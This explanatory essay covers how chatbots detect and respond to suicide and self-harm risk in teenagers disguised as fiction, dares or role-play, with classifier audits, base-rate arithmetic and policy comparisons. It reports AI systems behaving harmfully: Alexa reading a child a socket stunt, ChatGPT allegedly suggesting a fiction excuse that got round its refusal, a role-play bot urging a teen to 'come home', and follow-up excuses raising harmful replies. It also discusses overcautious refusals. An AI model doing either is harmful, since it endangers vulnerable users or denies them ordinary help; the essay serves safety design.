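If the system averages the risk scores for a video's picture and caption, a cheerful caption, which one would expect on a dare, can cancel out a dangerous picture. It seems safer to judge hazard mainly from the picture and intent mainly from the words, and to send the video to a reviewer if either score is high. Error rates measured on text don't carry over to video, so a platform has to test this approach on its own clips.

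### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* is unusually useful because it checked real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot, for cases the safety system had missed. Ash itself is supposed to recognise risk and suggest a crisis line, while a separate classifier monitors what the user writes. The classifier's fast first stage uses embeddings and flags messages generously, and a slower language model then checks those flags. If the model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

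The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A separate language model, the judge, assessed each conversation four times under the written policy. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

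| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's runs, out of four, needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and in 77 of them the chatbot had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One ended with an ambiguous abbreviation. In another, the user promised to contact somebody but got no hotline number. In the third, the chatbot calmed the user without giving any contacts, and the user later left grateful feedback. The researchers were right to count this last case as a failure because they had set the rule beforehand, though whether it was one is debatable.

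The study gives a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or 3 in 800. This rate is too low because the 800 flagged conversations include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Without those, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56 percent, if all 456 of the classifier's catches were real. In the 80 cases where the chatbot was the user's only source of help, it failed nearly 4 percent of the time.

The researchers also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's results. The clinicians found real risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so 6 of its 11 flags were correct. With so few cases, the true share of risky conversations it catches could be anywhere from 54 to 100 percent.

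All six users had received crisis resources. From this, the study concludes that the whole system fails in at most about 0.5 percent of conversations. But only 1 percent of conversations contained any risk, so the system could still be failing in about half of the risky conversations. The larger audit makes such a high failure rate unlikely, unless the judge misses a lot.

The classifier alone looks weaker than the whole system. If 1 percent of the 20,000 conversations involved risk, there were about 200 such cases, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40 percent. This estimate is shaky because it rests on six cases. If there were actually 400, the known misses would be 20 percent. Either way, Slingshot AI's product would be much less safe if it relied on the classifier and the chatbot did not also respond to risk.

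In September, the psychologists read anything the judge flagged in at least one of four runs. They couldn't keep up, and 84 percent of what they read was harmless. In December, the researchers required at least three flags in four runs. The amount the psychologists had to read fell by three-quarters, and about half of it was harmless. Confirmed cases also fell, from 45 to 35, though some of that drop may reflect the different month. The stricter threshold would still have caught all three September failures, because the judge had flagged each of them at least three times.

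Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded a fifth. The users had chosen a mental health app and agreed to take part in research, so they may speak more openly about suicide than a teenager writing a story for school. The study is good evidence for using more than one layer, but it doesn't report results for fiction or role-play separately.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

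OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users by September 2026 in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the 0.15 percent rate has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week have conversations with these explicit signs.

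The 0.15 percent figure covers users of all ages and counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out most disguised risk. A rate this low is also hard to measure, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless users would give a rate above 1 percent even if the true rate was 0.15 percent. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector alongside these estimates, but acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. In a separate post, the company wrote that when its systems failed to block content they should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds.

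Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a classifier that flags possible suicidal thoughts and also "fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm". The flag brings up a banner with helplines. The company's written protocol for suicide risk extends this to people asking how to help somebody else. A novelist and the fifteen-year-old would get the same banner, so the classifier wouldn't have to work out which of them was at risk. This also means that the number of banners isn't a reliable count of suicidal users.

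Anthropic's post reports scores for Claude's replies but gives no prevalence figure and no error rates for the classifier. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, replied appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86 percent of longer test conversations. The longer tests also covered less clear-cut situations, so length may not explain the whole gap. In an outside test with accounts posing as 13- to 17-year-olds, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm.

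*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct people to help.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people not at risk whom it flags.
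- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are really at risk.

A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds as if 99 percent of flags should be right. They aren't, because positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, the share of all users who are at risk:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

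If the base rate is OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent, then 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk and 998,500 are not. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag 1,350 of the people at risk and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 people who are not at risk. Only 11.9 percent of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to Ash's judge. In the random sample, its false-positive rate was 0.84 percent and about 55 percent of its flags were right. Real risk was present in 1 percent of those conversations. If the judge kept the same error rates on a service where that share was only 0.15 percent, about 15 percent of its flags would be right. A general chatbot company therefore can't expect as large a share of its flags to be right as a therapy app reports, even with an identical model.

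### When a second check repeats the mistake

The usual remedy is to check the flags again. Suppose a second check has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It keeps 1,215 of the 1,350 true flags and about 499 of the 9,985 false ones, so about 71 percent of the remaining flags are right. It also drops 135 true flags, which brings the total missed by the two checks to 285 of the 1,500 people at risk.

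A second check also greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read. With a billion users, the first check alone would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. If each reviewer spent five minutes per flag and worked 35 hours a week, the company would need roughly 27,000 reviewers, compared with about 4,100 after the second check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content it had to read. When a team is that short of time, the company ends up setting the threshold by how much the team can read, whatever it says about safety.

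However, the 71 percent figure assumes that the two checks make independent errors, and framing a message as a game, dare or story tends to break that assumption. The people whom the first check wrongly flags aren't a random selection of harmless users. Many will be horror writers, joking gamers or parents forwarding a warning, because their words look dangerous. A second model trained on similar text may misclassify the same messages. If it wrongly confirms 40 percent of the false flags rather than 5 percent, 3,994 of them remain and only 23 percent of the final flags are correct.

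Misses can overlap in the same way. If the first check classifies a disguised goodbye as ordinary fiction, the second check never receives it. The designer could let either check raise a flag on its own, but if both have learned to treat stories as harmless, both will miss the goodbye.

*Beyond Simulations* provides some evidence that one frame can affect many models. The researchers sent seven models prompts about suicide and self-harm, then followed up with a short, innocent-sounding excuse. Harmful replies became more common in six of the seven. Ash's rate rose from 0.4 to 10 percent, and Kimi K2's from 12.7 to 58.1 percent. Two of the increases were very small, and GPT-5.2's rate fell. The study measured replies rather than detection decisions, and sending a second message may itself have had an effect. Still, models from five companies mostly got worse, so a designer shouldn't assume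 that a second check is independent because it comes from a different supplier.

The second check would help more if it had different information from the first, such as the earlier conversation or the writer's answer to a direct question. Designers should also measure its error rate on the cases the first check flags. A 5 percent error rate measured on ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how it will perform on the hard cases it will receive.

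### Writers of dark fiction

Suppose that 50,000 of the million users write dark fiction, and that 0.3 percent of them are at risk, twice the overall rate. Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured either. The detector still has a sensitivity of 90 percent, but its false-positive rate rises to 10 percent because the stories are full of death. It flags 135 of the 150 writers at risk and 4,985 of the other 49,850. About 2.6 percent of these flags are correct, or 1 in 38.

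So the writers are more likely than other users to be at risk, but a flag on one of them is much less likely to be right. They make up 5 percent of users and receive half of the 9,985 false flags. For everyone else, the false-positive rate is about 0.5 percent and nearly 20 percent of flags are right. Overall figures don't show this difference, so a company that reports only those could have a detector that works tolerably for most people but is almost always wrong when it flags a writer.

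The assumed 90 percent sensitivity is also generous, because chatbots in the SAFE-Teen tests often missed indirect signs of suicide risk. If the detector caught only half of the writers at risk, about 1.5 percent of its flags on writers would be correct.

Exempting fiction would remove all 4,985 false alarms, but it would also lose all 135 true ones, and teenagers would soon learn that calling something a story switches the detector off. Whether exempting fiction is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag.

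### How likely the risk must be before acting

Let p be the probability that a person is at risk, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the company acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing both sides by C_FP + C_FN gives p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to act when p exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

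The harm of a miss is the good that this particular action would have done, on average, for a person at risk. This is less than the value of a life, because no banner saves everyone who sees it. The table uses made-up weights in which one needless help message counts as 1.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a help message | 1 | 99 | 1% |
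| Call the parents | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Call the police | 600 | 400 | 60% |

A needless help message usually causes only a moment's irritation. A needless call to parents can expose a secret, get a teenager punished or alert an abusive parent. A needless police visit can badly frighten a family and, in some places, put someone in physical danger. Calling the police may also help less than people hope if officers arrive long after the conversation.

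With these values, the help message is justified even for the flagged novelists, at 2.6 percent. Calling the parents isn't justified for them, or for the average person flagged by the first check, at 11.9 percent. Either call would be justified after two independent checks, at 71 percent. If the checks share their mistakes, the figure is 23 percent and even the call to parents isn't justified, so the decision to call can depend on whether anyone tested the checks for shared errors.

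Those percentages are group averages, and individuals differ. Someone who names tonight as the date and has the means at hand is more likely to be at risk, and failing to act would also do far more harm. If the harm assigned to not calling the police rises from 400 to 5,400, the threshold falls from 60 to 10 percent. An immediate threat to life can therefore justify a call that would be reckless in response to a vague remark.

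People will disagree about how harmful false alarms and missed cases are, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms. A school could ask its staff how many needless calls to parents they would accept for each necessary one. If the answer is three, the threshold is 25 percent. This question seems more useful to discuss than whether a detector should be "sensitive".

The rule also requires real probabilities, which a classifier's scores may not be. The company has to check how often messages that score 0.9, for example, actually involve risk. It has to check fiction separately, because the same score could mean an 80 percent chance of risk in ordinary chat and a 5 percent chance in a horror story. It can then use one detector with a different threshold for each action.

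### Alerts, privacy and trust

OpenAI already treats contacting someone outside the chat differently from showing the user a help message. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, described a system that automatically flags possible harm and sends the exchange to trained staff, who may alert the parents. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults. The user names a contact in advance, and that person must accept. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a trained reviewer checks the case before any notice is sent. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern but no part of the chat.

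These steps make a false alarm less harmful, so they justify a lower threshold than a surprise phone call would. If a friend gets a mistaken notice about a novelist, the friend can ask the novelist about it and won't have seen the novel's text. But a small review team with an hour per case still has to limit the number of flags, and the higher threshold this requires will miss more people at risk.

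Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in 2026. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in 450 prompts overall. That is very low, although it isn't a measure of sensitivity, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and some may not have warranted an alert.

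OpenAI disputes the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company said that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough but still produced no prompt alert. A log of when each account was linked, what the tester wrote and when any alert arrived would probably settle the disagreement. Even if OpenAI is right, parents might not be alerted if their child is in danger in the first hours after linking.

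Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a statement is. If so, that is a weakness in the design. History helps with hints, which may mean little one at a time, but a single clear statement of suicidal intent should lead to immediate review, even on a new account. Common Sense Media also noted that the public doesn't know how often the alerts fail or how long they take to reach parents.

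Reading more history also intrudes more on users' privacy. To connect the guitar with the bus pass, the detector has to keep or reread what a sixteen-year-old said in confidence, and most of the people whose chats it reads will never be at risk. Short-lived notes are better than a permanent file, provided the company deletes them and doesn't use them for anything else. Users should also be able to correct a note that wrongly attributes a character's death wish to them, although OpenAI doesn't mention a way to do this in its account of its summaries.

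False alarms can cause a detector to miss real cases later, because they reduce users' trust. If a girl's parents get a call about her short story, she and her friends may stop writing about dark subjects where adults can see. Some will switch to a chatbot with no safeguards. A company that counts only the first family's irritation as the harm of a false alarm will set its threshold too low. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

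Telling teenagers in advance what can trigger an alert and what their parents will see should limit the damage. Some will avoid the subject as a result, but that is probably a smaller loss than if they first learn about the system from a parent who has just received an alert.

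## How a chat model should answer a dare, a game or a story

A child can act on a chat model's first reply, which may be hours before a parent gets an alert. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge to do. According to the answer quoted in Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, Alexa introduced the challenge as something "found on the web", named a website, and described a stunt that involved touching a coin to live metal at a wall socket.

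According to WHDH's *Alexa voice assistant tells young girl to put penny in electrical outlet*, the girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been copying physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over on the floor while holding a shoe on one foot. The weather was bad and the girl wanted another challenge, but she had not asked for anything dangerous.

Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket* reports that Amazon told the BBC it had acted swiftly to fix the error, but the quoted statement doesn't explain what went wrong. Judging by the reply, Alexa matched the word "challenge" to a web page and read out a sentence from it without checking what would happen to a child who obeyed. The sentence sounds like part of a news article about a dangerous trend, so Alexa may have turned a warning into an instruction.

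Judging the act, as a human reviewer would, makes more sense than blocking the word "challenge", which would have prevented Alexa's answer but also ruled out the shoe challenge. Current chat models can make that judgement, and most would probably reject the coin stunt. A model that searches the web could still repeat Alexa's mistake if it passes on what it finds unchecked, so it has to check its own reply as well as the user's request.

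### What two families allege about fiction and role-play

In two lawsuits, parents allege that a chatbot contributed to their son's suicide, and fiction or role-play is part of each account.

Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In their *Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025), they allege that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it validated his thoughts. They also allege that ChatGPT told him it could help with questions about suicide if they were for a piece of writing, and that he then used that excuse.

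If that is true, ChatGPT made a mistake. After declining a question, a model shouldn't suggest a purpose for which it would answer, because the information is just as dangerous whatever the purpose, and the user now knows what to claim. The chat logs should show whether ChatGPT made the offer, but not whether he would have lived without it.

OpenAI said it was saddened by his death, and Dataconomy reports that it denies the allegations. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company blamed misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the chats, because a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between.

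The case is unresolved. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it in a proceeding to coordinate similar suits against OpenAI, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. In the Lebanese family's case, the father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. If he is right, abstract discussions, like stories, can hide danger.

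The other case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, is about role-play on Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026), she alleged that he killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a character from "Game of Thrones", encouraged him. In the last exchange quoted in Garcia's complaint, he told the character he would come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to.

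In the story, "coming home" means that the lovers reunite. But the boy's mother alleges that he had talked about suicide, and from a boy who had, the phrase could also mean goodbye. A chatbot that only continues the scene will miss this second meaning.

Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution, and pointed to notices telling users that the characters weren't real. Such a notice corrects a false belief about the character, but it would do little for a user who knows he is talking to a program and still means what he says about himself.

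In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims continue without deciding whether her account was true. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle. The court papers did not include the terms (Associated Press, 2026). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. That period ended in April. The settlement does not establish whether the role-play contributed to the boy's death.

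### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bans encouraging or enabling self-harm. It also requires a supportive reply when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user never mentions suicide. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary object that could also be a means of suicide. Naming a shop counts as a violation, although answering the same question from someone moving house would presumably be fine.

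It is also a violation for the model to answer a user who says they might kill themselves only by saying it isn't a therapist and giving a helpline number. The model should first acknowledge how the person feels, and it should never "change or quit the conversation". However, none of the sample replies about suicide, as printed, includes a question for the user. This is a particular weakness when the user presents a story, because without asking questions the model has little chance of telling a grieving writer from a suicidal one.

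A model can ask the fifteen-year-old "is this about you?" without breaking another OpenAI rule. In its section on illegal activity, the Model Spec tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because someone who means harm will give whatever answer gets them help. But here the model should leave out dangerous detail whatever the reply, so the writer can't get it by lying, and the question serves only to find out whether they need help.

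The Model Spec also lets a model translate or correct sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as it adds nothing dangerous. For example, it could fix the spelling in the fifteen-year-old's chapter. But the self-harm rules still apply, so it shouldn't polish what appears to be a real goodbye note.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it promises to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, and to treat them neither as adults nor with condescension. The higher-risk areas include dangerous activities, romantic role-play and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. CDO Magazine reports that the limits hold even if a teenager presents a request as fictional or hypothetical. This is best read as meaning that a teenager can't get something the model would otherwise withhold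 by calling it fiction, and it shouldn't stop a model from helping with a sad story.

The rules became stricter in August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for teenagers. Under the update, as quoted by Common Sense Media, the model should not enable first-person sexual or violent role-play with under-18s, even if it isn't graphic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. A chatbot playing a lover who waits for a teenager to come home would break these rules whether or not the teenager was suicidal.

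OpenAI is less precise about challenges. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that reduces "viral challenges", along with graphic content and extreme beauty ideals. ChatGPT would turn down the shoe challenge if it applied this to anything called a challenge, but it would miss the shed roof, which has no name, if it applied this only to famous challenges.

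Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, treats refusing to engage with fiction as overcautious. Claude should adapt its replies if there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not guess a user's age from weak evidence. It should also give emergency contacts or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if a business using the model has told it otherwise.

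Anthropic's consumer app is for adults only, and the company has said it closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. A fifteen-year-old in danger therefore has a reason to hide their age. If they do mention their age, Claude's reply should address the danger before anyone acts on the account.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and it later offered them guided interactive stories instead. Ending these chats keeps the chatbot from misreading a teenager during open-ended role-play, but only if the company correctly identifies the user as under 18. It also takes the chats away from teenagers who used them harmlessly.

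OpenAI's rules seem the most useful for designing replies because they include examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic's rules are more careful about fiction, but they leave the model to decide when a story is no longer just fiction.

### When the model has to guess the user's age

OpenAI's teen rules depend on knowing who is a teenager. Its age prediction model estimates this from the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. OpenAI says that when it isn't confident of a user's age, it applies the under-18 rules and gives adults a way to prove they are over 18.

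Common Sense Media tested this in 2026 with accounts registered to adults. Over many days of testing, the accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's announcement that anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 would get the teen version. OpenAI may have meant an age entered at sign-up. Testers' accounts may also differ from real teenagers' accounts in when they are used and what subjects they cover, but a plain statement of age should count for more than either of these.

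The test shows that the system can treat a minor as an adult, but not how often this happens among real users. Neither of OpenAI's teen announcements gives an error rate. To judge the system, readers need to know how often it makes this error and how often it treats adults as minors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system recognises 90 of them but also puts 5 percent of the 900 adults in teen mode. Ten minors then get the adult version and 45 adults get the teen version, so a third of the people in teen mode are adults. Defaulting to teen mode in doubtful cases would give fewer minors the adult version but put more adults in teen mode.

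These errors differ in severity. An adult novelist wrongly placed in teen mode can't get help with some violent scenes until they prove their age, which may mean handing over identity documents. A thirteen-year-old wrongly placed in adult mode can take part in role-play that OpenAI considers unsafe for them. OpenAI's default therefore seems right, as long as adults can prove their age easily and privately.

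If a user says they are 13, the chat model can apply the stricter rules for the rest of that conversation without waiting for the account to switch. This does little harm if the user was lying. Children under 13 need this most, because OpenAI's teen rules are written for ages 13 to 17 and a ten-year-old may be using a parent's account.

Fiction also makes a user's age harder to judge. "I'm thirteen and I hate my school" may be the first line of a novel by a 40-year-old. The model should give more weight to what users say outside the story, such as a mention of tomorrow's maths test. If it is still unsure, it can ask who the story is for.

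### Choosing a reply

A model has roughly five choices, which the table orders by how much they interrupt the conversation. The signals that a frame may hide real risk, such as a recent loss that the writer and the hero share, matter most in the third row.

| Reply | What supports it | If the user is probably a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Continue normally | The act is harmless, and nothing suggests that the story is about the writer | Keep the content suitable for their age |
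| Continue, but leave out usable detail | The scene involves a method of self-harm or a dangerous stunt | Leave out more, and don't act out violence in the first person |
| Ask a direct, kind question outside the story | One or two signals connect the story with the writer | Ask sooner, in short and plain words |
| Offer help | The writer says it is partly about them, or the signs are strong even without an answer | Help them choose an adult to tell, and don't promise to keep it secret |
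| Stop the story or the task | Continuing would help with a dangerous act, or with a goodbye that seems real | Urge them to get an adult now if the danger is immediate |

The model can skip rows. Someone who writes that the hero will do it tonight, and that they themselves have everything ready, needs help at once. The model can also move back up if the writer gives a convincing innocent answer. It shouldn't repeat the same question every few messages, but a new signal, such as a date, is a reason to ask again.

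When a user is planning a dangerous stunt, the model can refuse to help with it from the start and suggest something else that would get the same laugh or the same video. It should ask whether anyone is about to attempt the stunt and whether an adult is nearby. It has no reason to ask about suicide unless something else in the conversation suggests a risk of it. If another person is setting the tasks, the model should ask who that is and what they have threatened to do.

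A chat model should ask about self-harm on weaker evidence than it would need to interrupt a user on live video. Under the Model Spec's rules for live video, the model says nothing when a user leaves a pan on a lit stove, and speaks up when black smoke appears. Waiting works there because smoke usually gives some warning before a fire gets out of hand. A disguised goodbye may be the only warning anybody gets, and a question in a chat takes only a few seconds of the user's time.

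People disagree most about whether the model should end the conversation. OpenAI has a good reason for its rule against quitting a conversation about mental health, since a person in danger may have nobody else to talk to that night. But in their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines attack OpenAI's decision to keep ChatGPT talking. They say it replaced an earlier rule to refuse, and they see a chatbot that kept talking as part of the danger.

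Both concerns are reasonable, and a model can mostly address them by stopping the story but continuing to talk to the writer. It drops the character's voice, declines to write any more of the farewell, and says plainly that it wants to talk about what is happening to them. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a chatbot should never be a suicidal teenager's main company. They may be right about long conversations, so the model should keep steering the writer towards a person who can be with them.

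The model should also be honest about what it can do. Under the Model Spec, it is a violation for the assistant to tell a user frightened of a stranger outside that it is calling the police. A suicidal teenager told the same thing may believe help is coming and not call anyone else.

### The case for leaving the story alone

Most people who write about suicide are not about to attempt it. Novelists and songwriters have long written about it, and teenagers study "Romeo and Juliet" at school. If a pupil asks why Juliet kills herself and the chatbot replies only with a helpline number, the pupil will conclude that it is useless for homework.

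Writing can also be a way to cope. In many trials, people who wrote about painful experiences benefited a little on average. Most participants wrote privately about their own lives, so the trials are weak evidence about a teenager who writes fiction with a chatbot. Still, they make it plausible that writing a dark chapter helps the writer, and that an alarmed reply could interfere with that.

A scripted reply may also end a disclosure that has just begun. Clinicians' and researchers' warnings about refusals are mostly expert opinion, and Goel and colleagues rated the text of replies without following what people did after reading them. A chatbot company could run a better test by comparing how often users say more after a scripted helpline message and after a question that includes the same helpline number, although a user who keeps talking isn't necessarily safer.

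Chatbots also often fail to offer help when they should. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that its testers considered warranted, even after the launch of the teen version. The testers wrote the prompts and judged which ones called for a referral, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails real teenagers. It still suggests that a company shouldn't respond to complaints about helpline messages by just showing fewer of them.

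The best evidence is against the fear some people have that asking about suicide will put the idea in a young person's head. In a randomised trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 New York State high school students. Students whose first survey included questions about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than students whose first survey did not. A school survey is different from a chatbot that interrupts a story, but if the question itself were dangerous, a trial of that size should have shown some sign of it.

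None of this evidence tests the choice a chat model faces, but it seems to favour asking a short question while continuing to help, over staying silent or giving a scripted referral. The question does little harm to a novelist, who can answer no and carry on, and it gives a suicidal teenager an easy way to say so. If a student wants help with a school essay on Shakespeare and the conversation contains nothing personal, the model should just help.

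### The jump from the shed roof

The ten-year-old from the opening example writes: "my whole class is filming jumps off a shed roof onto a trampoline. how do i make mine look higher than everyone elses"

A poor reply would be: "I can't help with dangerous challenges. If you are thinking about hurting yourself, please contact a crisis line. You are not alone."

She isn't thinking about hurting herself, so most of the reply will puzzle her. It also leaves out what is dangerous about the roof. She still needs a video, and her only plan is to jump.

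A better reply would be: "You can make a small bounce look huge. Get a friend to hold the phone low, next to the trampoline, and point it up so there's only sky behind you. Don't jump off the roof, though. The trampoline can throw you off sideways, and you could break your neck. Is anyone up there now?"

This reply starts with something she wants, so she is more likely to read the rest. It names one injury and how it happens, instead of relying on a young child's understanding of death. The question at the end is about her classmates because the whole class is involved.

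If she answers that Maya is climbing up, the model should stop discussing the video and keep its reply very short: "Tell Maya to sit down and stay still. Then go and get a grown-up, right now." If she says instead that everyone will call her a chicken, the model can help with that, because the dare is probably about winning approval. It could suggest that she tell the others her video is a camera trick and make them guess how she did it.

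The model should not tell her how to land, even if she might jump anyway. Landing advice would make the jump sound manageable to a child who has just been offered an easier way to get her video. Such advice could be right for an older teenager training with a coach.

### The last chapter

The fifteen-year-old has mentioned that they play the cello and that a friend died last month. Now they write: "last chapter. danny gives his cello to his sister and goes round saying bye to everyone. can you make the goodbyes sadder"

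A poor reply would provide three polished farewells and add: "This is beautiful. You can feel that Danny is finally at peace."

As writing, the reply may be what the writer asked for, but the model ignored the dead friend and the cello and praised Danny's departure as a kind of peace. If Danny stands for the writer, the model has helped with a goodbye and approved of it.

A better reply would be: "Giving away the cello is the strongest moment in this chapter. Can I step outside the story for a minute? You told me your friend died last month, and Danny has lost a friend too. Is any of this about you? Are you having thoughts of killing yourself? Whatever the answer is, we can keep talking."

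The reply explains why the model is asking, so the question is less likely to feel like an accusation. It asks in plain words because a vague "are you okay?" is easy to brush off. It also doesn't make help with the story depend on the user answering no.

The writer might answer: "no!! hes moving to canada, its for english. i do miss her tho." The model can accept this and return to the chapter. It might suggest that the goodbyes would be sadder if Danny kept making jokes and never quite said what he meant. It should also acknowledge the writer's grief for the friend, which matters even if the writer isn't in danger. A denial doesn't rule out risk, so the model should keep the earlier conversation in mind, but it has no reason to treat every later sad sentence as a warning.

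If the writer says "idk. sometimes", the model should pause the story. It could reply: "I'm really glad you told me. Let's leave Danny for now. Are you thinking about doing something today?" If the answer is yes, it should urge them to call the emergency services or a crisis line and to go to someone who can stay with them. If the answer is no, it can ask who they would find easiest to tell and offer to help write the text. In either case, it should give a crisis line and ask one question at a time, so that the writer doesn't feel they are filling in a form.

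The hardest answer to interpret is "just write it", because the writer may be irritated or may not want to lie. The model shouldn't write the goodbyes yet. It can say that it is still wondering about the question, give a crisis line in one sentence, and offer to work on a different scene, such as the day Danny met his friend. If the story is only fiction, the writer loses some help with a few paragraphs and can write them alone.

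## Testing for missed risk and for overreaction

A chatbot company that adopts reply rules like these still has to measure how often its model misses a writer in danger and how often it alarms a writer who is fine. Researchers call the second error over-refusal, which here includes alarmed replies to safe requests as well as refusals. The company has to test for both because a model can easily avoid one error by making the other more often. A model that refuses every sad story will never polish a suicidal teenager's goodbye, so it would get full marks on a test that measured only missed risk, even though it would also refuse novelists. A model that never interrupts a story would get full marks on a test that measured only over-refusal, even though it would miss writers in danger.

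### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, two messages differ in only one respect. Testers can change only the frame. For example, a teenager who has given away a guitar and won't need a bus pass after Friday says so directly in one message, and mentions it while asking for help with a story in the other. Testers can also change only the risk, by keeping the story the same but adding that the writer's family is moving house on Friday.

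Suppose testers write 50 situations in all four versions, which makes 200 items, and get these invented results:

| | Direct message | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk: chatbot misses it | 4 of 50 (8%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
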